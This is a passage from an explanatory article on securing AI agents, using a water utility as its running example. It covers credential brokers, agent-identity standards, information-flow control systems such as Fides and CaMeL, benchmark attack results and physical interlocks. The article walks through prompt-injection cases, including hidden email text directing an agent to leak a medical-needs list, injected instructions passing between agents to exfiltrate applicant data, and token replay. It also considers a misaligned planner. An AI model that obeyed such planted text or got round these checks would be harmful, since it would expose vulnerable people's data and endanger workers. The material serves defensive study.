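Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python and set it against a system in which every sub-agent inherits one broad credential. They tried four attacks on each:

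- misusing an agent's legitimate authority
- replaying a stolen token
- gaining extra permissions through injected text
- taking over a sub-agent that holds too much authority

All four attacks succeeded against the broad credential and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average with the broker and all 8,100 with the broad credential.

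The 1.5 is just the average size of the jobs that the scenarios delegated, so it is less impressive than it sounds. It shows that the broker enforces the scope it receives, but a real purchasing job might need fifty permissions. The broker also can't stop every misuse of legitimate authority. If a credential covers one bearing, the broker blocks an order for ten pumps, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting the utility to buy a bearing it doesn't need.

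In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. The later checks therefore depend on the first step, in which the server certifies the program's identity.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4. A model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Putting the broker on a separate server would add a network trip, which would take far longer than the decision but usually much less time than the model call. The added delay is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. Dantuluri and Sundi expect most of the cost to come from running the broker and the identity system around it.

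The broker's two developers have not connected it to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model. The broker represents every action as a tool paired with a resource, so a real deployment would have to translate each tool call into that form without error. Both developers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to test.

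### The state of the standards

Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine existing standards and token designs with their eight requirements and found that none met all eight. Together, the standards cover most of what a chain of agents needs, but there is no agreed way to combine them so that every hand-over produces a narrower, short-lived credential tied to the next agent. At least three efforts are relevant to this problem.

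The first is NIST's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February and received more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter.

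NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide. On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still asks for comments on the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Separately, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

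*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman and colleagues, who come from six companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, propose best practices based on OAuth and existing work on workload identity, without inventing a new protocol. In an early version, they called permanent keys "an antipattern for agent identity", as quoted in *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a post by SecureW2, which has a commercial interest in certificates. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That gives it more standing than a private proposal, but it is still a draft and may change.

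MCP's authorisation rules, as revised in July 2026, are based on OAuth and already in use. Each token has to name the server it is for, so a token for the work-order system doesn't work on the purchasing system. But the rules don't narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next. Silverlock adds that they apply only to HTTP connections and don't define which tools an agent may call or with what arguments. The utility would have to write the $400 limit into the harness or the purchasing tool.

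Many operators don't get as far as applying those rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. The survey also included tests of 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. For now, most of these servers would probably benefit more from a correct installation of the current standard than from a better standard.

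### When two valid purchases are one too many

Suppose every component works as designed, and the engineer authorises buying one spare pump. The maintenance agent asks two sub-agents to search different suppliers and gives each a credential to buy one pump. Both credentials are as narrow as the engineer's permission, and neither sub-agent exceeds its limit, but the utility ends up with two pumps.

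A credential can't prevent this by itself because it carries no record of what the other sub-agent has done. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared reservation. Before buying, a sub-agent has to reserve part of the task's allowance in a common record. If *Q* is the number of pumps the engineer allowed, the record keeps

pumps bought + pumps reserved ≤ *Q*.

Checking the allowance and reserving it must be one indivisible step. Otherwise both sub-agents could check at the same moment, find one pump available, and each reserve it. The maintenance agent could avoid needing the shared record by giving the whole allowance to one sub-agent, but then the other couldn't buy even if it found a better price.

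Retries cause a similar problem. A sub-agent orders the pump, the connection drops, and no confirmation arrives. An ordinary program sends the same order again with the same identifying number, and the supplier's system recognises the duplicate. An agent may instead try another supplier or order the pump as separate components, and then no number matches. For this reason, Zhou and Zhang would keep the original reservation in place until somebody finds out what happened to the first order. If both orders must draw on the same reservation, the second one fails, even if the agent has changed the supplier or the items.

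### What revocation can still stop

Suppose the utility discovers that a hostile email has misled the purchasing sub-agent, and revokes the sub-agent's credential. If the sub-agent hasn't placed the order yet, the purchasing system will refuse it. If the order has gone through, somebody has to cancel it with the supplier. Revocation can't recover any confidential information the sub-agent has already sent out.

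OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending the task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop a program that is already running. The utility has to do both, then check that any work the agent delegated has also stopped.

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage when a revocation fails to arrive. But at one order a second, a sub-agent with a faulty or overly broad credential could still place 600 orders before the credential expired after ten minutes.

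Revoking too much access also does harm. If two engineers use the same purchasing sub-agent, withdrawing one engineer's task shouldn't stop the other's. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, records who authorised whom and maintains a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain of authority remains. The utility would need to override that rule if the sub-agent were compromised.

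### Who acted, and whether the act was right

The sub-agent may order a bearing that is one size too small if the maintenance agent put the wrong model number into the request. The credential then names the same wrong model, every signature is genuine, and the purchasing system accepts the order. The log will correctly show who asked for the repair and which agent bought the part, but none of these controls checks whether the bearing fits.

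Identity controls limit the mistake to one bearing and show the utility where it arose, but they aren't designed to check whether the agent chose the right part. They do allow other rules, such as requiring an engineer to confirm the model number. They also depend on permissions that match the agent's current work, and those permissions can become outdated. The engineer's name at the top of the log doesn't mean that the engineer chose the part, although OpenAI holds that the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome.

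The chain also assumes that the agent works for one person at a time. Silverlock acknowledges that his design does not solve the case of an agent that serves a whole team. At the utility, a customer-service officer is allowed to read the medical-needs list, but a contractor manager is not. Both ask the same agent questions in a shared channel. If the agent reads the list for the officer and then uses it to answer the manager, it discloses the data even though both people signed in correctly.

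The utility could run a separate agent for each person, or let the shared agent use only what everyone in the channel may see. Either choice makes the agent less useful to the team. Silverlock suggests labelling each piece of data with the authority under which the agent obtained it, and checking that label against the permissions of whoever is asking now. Software outside the model would have to track these labels, because the model can't be relied on to preserve them when it writes an answer.

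## Limits on what an agent may read and disclose

The simplest data control limits which records the agent's search can return, because software doesn't have to keep track of a secret the agent has never read. If the contractor manager asks the water utility's agent about a street, the customer database applies the manager's own permissions to the search, so the rows about medical needs never reach the prompt.

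The SANS and AWS guidance recommends enforcing these limits in the access system a company already runs. Under the guidance, as Help Net Security reports, an agent shouldn't be able to open a record if the person it acts for can't open it in the ordinary application.

A filter can also be narrower than the user's permissions. Suppose the medical-needs list covers 1,900 households, four of them in the street where the pump repair will cut off the water. The supervisor may read all 1,900 records, but the agent needs only those four for this job. If the database takes the street from the work order rather than from the model's request, an attack during this job can expose the records of at most four households.

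Those four are still at risk. The supervisor is allowed to see them, so the agent is too, and a filter on searches doesn't stop the agent from pasting them into a reply to a contractor.

### Three capabilities in one agent

An attacker can steal those records by prompt injection only if the agent can read them, also reads text the attacker wrote, and can send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks the attack, but the utility then loses whatever it used that capability for.

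| Capability removed | Why the theft fails | What the utility loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | It can't check whether a shut-off affects someone on dialysis |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The attacker can't get an instruction to the agent | It can't read contractors' emails |
| A way to send data out | The agent may obey, but the data stays inside | A person has to send every reply |

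Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two" (2025), allows an agent two of the three capabilities in a session and calls for human supervision if the job needs all three. Meta also widened the third capability, sending data, to include changing things, so the rule covers an email with injected instructions that make the agent order ten pumps, even though no data is stolen. The SANS and AWS guidance keeps the narrower wording but applies the rule to every component of a system.

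The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because many tools can send data out. A parts search on a supplier's website sends the supplier whatever the agent types. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't help if the one that reads emails can pass instructions to the one that reads the list. The rule is meant to stop attackers, so an agent that reads no untrusted text can still send the list to the wrong person by mistake.

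This utility needs all three capabilities for an ordinary repair. It could have a person approve every reply, or block only the flow of information from the list to anyone outside.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control takes the second approach. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go and what it may influence. Denning worked out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied the approach to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), using a Microsoft system called Fides.

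In Fides, the trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and data is untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it. The secrecy label can be "public" or "secret", but a list of the people who may read the data is more useful. When software derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the result inherits the stricter label:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*).

The symbol ⊔ denotes a join. For trust, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For secrecy, only people who may read both inputs may read the result, *z*. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read *x*, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read *y*, then only Ben and Cal may read *z*.

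The same rule applies to a language model. Its output inherits the combined label of everything in its prompt, because software can't precisely trace which parts of the prompt influenced the answer.

Fides checks the labels just before each tool call, using two basic policies:

- Trusted action: the agent may do something consequential only if the call and its arguments come from trusted data.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the set of readers, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

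A system can require both policies or accept either. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Microsoft design that lets an outgoing message pass if it meets either one. The design assumes that if no untrusted text influenced the decision to disclose something, the user presumably wanted it disclosed. That assumption is fair when the threat is prompt injection, but poor when the model itself is mistaken or misaligned. For the medical-needs list, the utility should always require a permitted flow.

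Strict labels would block some legitimate work, so information-flow control allows two kinds of authorised exception. Declassification lets a wider group read secret data, or something derived from it. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence a decision that normally requires trusted data.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. If the user reads and endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items; otherwise the user would have to approve ten separate actions. They left declassification out of their design because whether it is appropriate to disclose something depends so much on the situation, and they would rather have a person approve each disclosure.

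### Blocking the list and releasing a count

Suppose the contractor emails to ask how many vulnerable households the utility has to warn before the repair. The email also contains hidden text, below the signature, instructing the agent to attach the medical-needs list. The agent reads the email and the list, then drafts a reply containing the answer and the attachment.

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
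|---|---|---|
| Contractor's email | Untrusted | Supervisor, customer-service officer, contractor |
| Medical-needs list | Trusted | Supervisor, customer-service officer |
| Draft reply, based on both | Untrusted | Supervisor, customer-service officer |
| Count released under an approved rule | Trusted | Supervisor, customer-service officer, contractor |

The check that runs before the mail tool blocks the draft because the contractor is not among the draft's permitted readers. It would block the draft even if the model had only misunderstood the question.

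The contractor still needs an answer, so the utility approves a declassification rule that covers only the count. For each open work order, a small fixed program counts the listed households in the shut-off area and releases the count to the contractor named on the order. The program takes the area from the work order, so the email can't change it. The model shouldn't do the counting, because after reading both the list and the hidden text, it might report a house number as the "count".

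The decision to send the count still depends on an untrusted email. The utility can have a separate model with no tools read the email and report only whether the contractor wants to know how many households to warn. A second rule endorses a "yes" only for sending a standard reply with the count filled in. If an attacker manipulates the model into a false "yes", the contractor receives a count it didn't request.

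Fides builds this idea into its labels. It ranks a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a fixed list, and both below free text, because a short answer has less room for a hidden instruction or a stolen record. But a short answer can still decide something important. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a system asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release. A one-word "yes" could release the whole draft, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to approve it. The utility can accept the contractor's email as evidence of what the contractor wants, but never as permission to share the list.

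### Planning without reading the email

The join rule soon interferes with an ordinary agent's work. Once the agent has read one contractor's email, its whole prompt is untrusted, and the trusted-action policy stops it from ordering a bearing.

Willison had suggested the Dual LLM pattern as a way around this in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL and Fides both build on this pattern.

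CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Its planner writes the whole plan as a program before anything reads the data. If the supervisor asks the agent to put the contractor's repair date in the calendar, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planner receives the supervisor's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that fetches the latest email, has the quarantined model extract the date, and creates a calendar entry.
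2. An interpreter, which is software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The planner never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model extracts the date. The interpreter tags the date with its origin and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the policies, which are themselves small Python functions.

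CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they serve a different purpose from Hardy's tokens. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable. Hidden text in the email could put the wrong date in the calendar, but it couldn't add a step that opens the medical-needs list. If the program already contains a choice between two steps, the text may affect which one runs.

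The planner writes code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs a description of what each tool returns. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of every tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well. CaMeL is also a bad fit for a request such as "do what the contractor's email asks", because nobody can write that plan without reading the email.

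Fides keeps the usual loop, in which the planner chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the prompt, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask the quarantined model a question about it. If the planner opens the variable, the prompt becomes untrusted and Fides blocks consequential actions for the rest of the task. A Fides agent can therefore change its plan after reading an email, but may be unable to carry out the new plan without approval.

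### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The attacks are instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads.

Costa and colleagues first tested Fides with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. With its policy checks off, Fides carried out 21, so hiding untrusted text wasn't enough by itself. With the checks on, it carried out none. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successful attacks against Fides, but the researchers inspected them by hand and rejected them.

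The protection was expensive. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Some of these failures are intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened variables it didn't need. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised Fides's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

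Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built Fides, later re-ran it on newer models. Fides completed 50% of tasks with o3-mini and no human help, and 76% with o4-mini when a person could approve calls that failed a check. They also designed Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, this raised the share of tasks completed without human help from 50% to 59%.

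Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL through a tougher test with more recent models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised sub-agents, had an orchestrating agent assign the work, and attempted 949 attacks for each model and arrangement. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
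| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handoff between agents. In a separate demonstration, the orchestrator had one agent fetch information about job applicants from a database, summarised it with its quarantined model, and told another agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database ended up in that message. The planners of the orchestrator and the first agent never saw the instruction, but the last agent's planner read it as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

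The system still leaked even though every agent ran CaMeL correctly. The utility would have the same weakness if its maintenance agent copied text from a contractor's email into its instructions to the purchasing sub-agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool result from entering it. The other carries data with its tags attached, and the receiving planner can't see the contents.

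CaMeL also lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models on AssetOpsBench, another test in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, and adding the second channel lowered their completion by less than one further point. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs, though not quite steadily.

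The zeros in the last column deserve some caution. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's data policies, so they tested whether planted text could add steps to a plan but not whether the release check works. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper, so the test isn't fully independent. The attacks were also fixed in advance, which Nasr and colleagues found can make weak defences look strong. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

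*AutoDojo* (2026) addresses that last problem with a benchmark that repeatedly rewrites its attacks to suit each defence. CaMeL and another system, ROPE, were the most robust defences in its tests. Both restrict where each tool argument may come from, so rewording the malicious text does little to help an attacker. *ToolFence* (2026) also re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than simpler defences based on prompts or filters.

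### When the labels are wrong

Both systems depend on correct labels, which AgentDojo doesn't supply. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a real utility has no list of where attacks will appear. Fides's perfect score therefore shows only that the checks work when the labels are right, not that Fides would stop every attack in an office.

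Labels can be wrong for ordinary reasons. An engineer might save a contractor's document in the utility's own archive, where software labels everything as trusted. Fides can use an email's sender and recipients to work out who may read it, but someone may have properly shared the email with other people since. The label is then too strict, and the agent can't send the email to a colleague who already has it.

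The cautious default is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and confidential, so that a missing label blocks a task rather than causing a leak. But if tasks are blocked every day, staff will want to loosen the defaults. Costa and colleagues mention the shortcut of upgrading a document to trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. Since attackers got past every detector that Nasr and colleagues tested, the utility shouldn't use one to decide what may influence a parts order.

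The software around each tool must also label that tool's results correctly. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. Under the old policy, the tool would still count as internal, and the agent could pass it the medical-needs list.

### Harm that breaks no rule

Harmful text can get through even when the labels are correct. Suppose the quarantined model summarises the contractor's emails for the supervisor, and hidden text in one of them makes it write that the pump no longer needs repair. The supervisor is allowed to read the summary, and the hidden text never reached the planner, so no check fails. Costa and colleagues describe a similar attack that produces an empty summary. They don't count such attacks as successful injections if the text doesn't change the agent's actions or reveal anything secret.

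The utility could require every argument to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of an outside email. A more practical measure is to show the supervisor that the summary comes from untrusted mail. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and origins when a person has to approve an action. This may make the supervisor more careful, but the check is only advisory.

An agent's actions can also reveal secret data, even when its text does not. Suppose the agent books a water tanker for a street only when someone there is on the medical-needs list. The tanker company never receives the list, but it can work out from its bookings which streets have someone on it. Fides does not prevent this kind of leak. To do so, it would have to block almost any action visible to outsiders after the agent reads secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

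Both designs trust the user, the planner and the tools, and treat outside data as the threat. A misaligned planner could write a harmful program without any injection. If the permitted-flow policy is active, the check would still stop that program from emailing the list to a contractor. It wouldn't stop the program from choosing a dangerous pump setting, because the setting isn't secret and the planner's own decisions count as trusted.

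### What an agent can work out

An agent may also infer confidential information from records it is allowed to read. *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Token Security, describes a hypothetical retail assistant with no access to customers' personal details. Asked who is likely to cancel a subscription, the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories, all of which it has permission to read, and produces a list of identifiable people.

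The utility could have the same problem even if it withheld the medical-needs list. A work order might include a note to knock before shutting off the water at number 12. The meter there might show heavy use on three nights a week, and the parking records might include regular deliveries from a medical supplier. All maintenance staff are allowed to read each of these records, which together suggest that someone at number 12 is on home dialysis.

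The join rule doesn't help here, because it gives the conclusion the strictest label among its sources, and maintenance staff may read all three. The label therefore lets them read the conclusion too, even though it is more sensitive than any of the sources.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats the right to infer something as separate from the right to read the data behind it. This distinction is useful but difficult to enforce. A rule could restrict any statement about a resident's health to those allowed to read the medical-needs list. To apply it, software would have to recognise such statements in free text, probably with another model.

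An enforced limit has to be cruder. The utility can stop a single task from retrieving meter readings, parking records and work-order notes for the same address. A pump repair rarely needs all three, so the limit would block little legitimate work. However, it only covers combinations that someone has already recognized as dangerous.

The retail assistant in TechRadar's article can draw its conclusions because it can search several systems at once. Narrower access would leave it with less to combine, so the article goes too far in suggesting that access control is nearly obsolete. Among other remedies, the article proposes models that detect suspicious inference, but its examples are invented, so it provides no evidence of how well such models work.

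Releases that are each approved can together reveal too much. Suppose the counting program reports four listed households in a street, then three when number 12 is excluded. Anyone who sees both answers knows that number 12 is on the list. The utility can reduce this risk by allowing one count per work order and setting a minimum size for the area. It also needs a record of earlier answers, because each count looks harmless by itself. GAAP, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, keeps this kind of record for disclosures across tasks.

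### What the agent keeps

Many agents save notes so that they can continue a job later or remember a user's preferences. Darapaneni and colleagues treat "remembered" as a separate state of information, which raises its own questions about origin, accuracy, legal basis and how long to keep it. For example, the household at number 12 may come off the medical-needs list because the patient has moved away, while the agent's note from March still lists it as needing a warning.

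Permissions can also change after the agent has saved something. If a customer-service officer moves to another department, the database will block the officer's next search, but the agent may still answer the question from a copy in its memory. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access to a source blocks future reads but leaves stored information in place. The utility would have to check the officer's current permissions each time the agent uses a saved note, and delete copies when the original record is deleted.

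Memory can also make untrusted text look trusted. On Monday the agent reads a contractor's email and writes a note saying that invoices now go to a new account. On Friday it reads the note, and if the label is missing, the contractor's claim looks like the utility's own information. The attack between CaMeL agents exploited the same weakness, but here the agent passes the text to itself.

A summary can lose the limits on an approval. For example, a supervisor may agree to send one report to one contractor, but the summary may say only "supervisor approved sharing reports". Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. They consider this an open problem because the links are hard to maintain once a model has combined and rewritten several sources.

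Logs, like memory, retain what the agent reads. The SANS and AWS guidance calls for storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. If the agent has looked up the medical-needs list, the log now contains part of it, possibly for years, and the database's permissions don't protect that copy. For this reason, OpenAI and Silverlock advise against keeping everything. The utility could log each record's identifier and labels instead of its contents. An investigator could then see that the agent opened the entry for number 12 and where it sent the result, but would need separate permission to read the entry.

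## Tracing an agent's actions to their physical effects

The water utility's agent has no permission to use the pump controller, but it may still be able to start a pump. Suppose the utility lets the agent close a work order when a contractor reports that a repair is finished. The "close work order" tool changes one field in a database. However, the maintenance system keeps a hold on any pump with an open work order. The utility's engineers added a rule that automatically lifts the hold when the last order closes, so that nobody would forget to put a repaired pump back into service. If the pressure in that part of town is low, the control system then starts the pump.

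If the agent misreads the contractor's email and closes the order too early, a technician may still have their hands in the machine. The identity and data controls would not prevent this, because the agent is acting under its own identity, has permission to close the order, and sends no confidential data outside the utility.

This also changes the worst harm the agent can cause before someone else makes an independent decision, from disclosure of the medical-needs list to a serious injury.

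Engineers can draw an action map to look in advance for links between an agent's actions and physical effects. The map records the effects each permitted action can have, directly or through other systems.

### Drawing the map

1. List the actions. For each tool, the engineers write down every operation it offers and the arguments it accepts. They include text that people act on, such as the pump settings the agent proposes to the operator.
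2. Record what each action changes directly. Closing an order changes its status. A reply to a contractor puts a message in an inbox.
3. Follow the links. The engineers ask which programs, schedules and people react to each change, and what those change in turn. They continue until they reach a device, or a person who makes a decision using information of their own.
4. Mark the effects that are dangerous or irreversible. An injury may be both. A surplus bearing is neither, because the utility can keep it for the next repair.
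5. Put an enforced limit on every path from the agent to a marked effect.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong because several paths can lead to the same effect. The agent might cause pump 7 to restart by closing the work order, by changing the pump's listed status to "available", or by persuading the operator to start it. If the harness only stops the agent from closing orders on pump 7, the other two paths remain open. Because every path ends at the pump, a limit at the pump covers all three, as well as any the engineers missed.

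Part of the utility's map might look like this:

| Agent's action | What happens next | Worst effect | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a work order | The hold lifts, and the control system may start the pump | Injury to a technician | A switch beside the pump blocks every remote start until the technician turns it back |
| Propose a pressure | The operator accepts, and the controller speeds up the pump | A burst main | The controller refuses any setting above 4.5 bar and any change faster than 0.02 bar a minute |
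| Order a part | A technician fits it | A failed pump | The purchasing system accepts only parts on the manufacturer's list for that pump |
| Reply to a contractor | The contractor's crew closes a valve on the wrong day | No water for a household on dialysis | The valve has a lock, and the control room keeps the key |

The limits in the first two rows are interlocks, which are devices or rules beside a machine that block unsafe commands, whoever sends them. They would also protect the technician from a tired operator's mistakes or a bug in the maintenance system.

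For the first row, the utility could instead delete the automatic rule and have an operator start each repaired pump. That would remove one path completely, but sooner or later an operator would forget and leave a working pump idle. The engineers added the rule to prevent that.

### How long a rate limit leaves

The second row contains two limits. The ceiling of 4.5 bar restricts how high the pressure can go, and the rate limit restricts how fast it can get there. (One bar is roughly the pressure of the atmosphere at sea level.) If *p*₀ is the pressure now, *p*ₘₐₓ the ceiling and *r* the fastest permitted change, the time *t* to reach the ceiling satisfies

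*t* ≥ (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*₀) / *r* = (4.5 − 3.6) / 0.02 = 45 minutes.

A rise from 3.6 bar to the ceiling therefore takes at least 45 minutes, however many bad proposals the agent makes and whatever its reasons. The operator can calculate this minimum without predicting the model's behaviour, and has at least that long to notice the rise and reverse it.

An alarm at 4.1 bar leaves the operator only 20 minutes. If an engineer needs half an hour to drive to the pumping station, the alarm has to sound at 3.9 bar or lower.

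The calculation depends on how the engineers set the limit. It has to apply to the total change in each minute, because a limit on each command would let the agent make a large change by sending ten commands in a row. It also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. The limit covers only changes made through this controller. A valve that shuts suddenly further down the pipe can cause a pressure surge within seconds, so the pipes still need a mechanical relief valve.

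The same rate limit shouldn't slow down an operator who is correcting the pressure. An operator who notices the problem at 4.5 bar would otherwise need another 45 minutes to bring the pressure back down. The utility could let staff override the limit at a panel beside the pump, which would also help when firefighters suddenly need more water. It should also set a minimum pressure, since too little pressure can harm a street too.

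### Comparing what the controls allow with what the policy permits

The action map shows what can happen, and the utility then has to compare this with what it meant to permit. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *P* is the policy that someone approved.
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that put the policy into practice.
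- ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms.
- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right.

In Zhou and Zhang's email example, the policy let the agent send one summary, *S*, to one person, Alice, but the credential let it send any mail to anyone. The allowed effects therefore include a message to Bob. α maps that message to "send *S* to Bob", which is not in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. Because the condition concerns what the controls allow, it fails even if the agent never writes to Bob.

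To meet the condition, either the mail service has to check the recipient, or another program has to do so before the message reaches the mail service.

The condition works in only one direction. A system that blocks every message satisfies it and is useless.

For the pump, the result depends mostly on α. Suppose the policy lets the agent close finished work orders but not start pumps. If α translates the new status only as "order closed", the condition appears to hold. The problem shows up only if α also includes "pump 7 may start". The engineers get that information from the action map, so if the map is missing a link, they can wrongly conclude that the controls match the policy.

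According to Zhou and Zhang, software can check the condition automatically if three requirements are met. The policy and the tools' effects must be written in a restricted form that a program can always evaluate, such as fixed lists of values or the logic language Datalog. The translation must err toward including too many effects rather than too few. Finally, the agent must have no way to act outside the controls. If a policy limits totals or the order of events, as the pressure rule does, both sides of the condition must describe whole histories instead of single actions.

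To supply the list of effects, Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts. An effect contract is an explicit description of the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and the changes the tool may make to other systems. A contract for "close work order" might read:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Reads | The work order and the contractor's report |
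| Sends outside the utility | Nothing |
| Changes | The order's status and the hold on the pump |
| Possible later effect | The pump starts if the pressure is low |

Before each call, a program outside the model could compare the contract with the policy. The program would block legitimate work if the contract listed impossible effects, and would allow harm if the contract left out a real one.

Some existing systems do part of this. In AC4A, the application supplies functions that work out which permissions a call needs. ceLLMate links an action such as a purchase to the web requests that carry it out. Both cover only software, so the utility's engineers would still have to specify what happens at the pump. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts as a research direction but report no trial of them.

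### Judging an action by the steps before it

Closing a work order is safe after the technician has finished the work but dangerous before then. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the call can't separate the safe case from the dangerous one.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes policies on paths, which judge an agent's next action by the steps it has already taken. In one example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company, the same combination that could leak the medical-needs list.

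In slightly simplified notation, each policy is a function

π(*A*, *H*, *s*, Σ),

where *A* is the agent, *H* the history of its steps so far, *s* the action it proposes, and Σ a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores everything except the agent and the type of action.

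At the utility, one such policy could return 1, which blocks the call, unless the history contains both a sign-off from the technician and a signal that the technician has turned the switch beside the pump back to remote operation. The agent's own statement that the repair is finished wouldn't count.

The maintenance agents need a shared record for the same reason as the two sub-agents that each bought a pump. If two pumps supply one part of town and two agents each take a different pump out of service, each agent's own history looks acceptable, but together the agents have cut off the water.

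The software can keep a few values up to date, such as whether someone has given approval and how sensitive the data has been so far, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history at every step. Kaptein and colleagues also require the function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. An investigator can then reproduce any decision from the log.

To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues use

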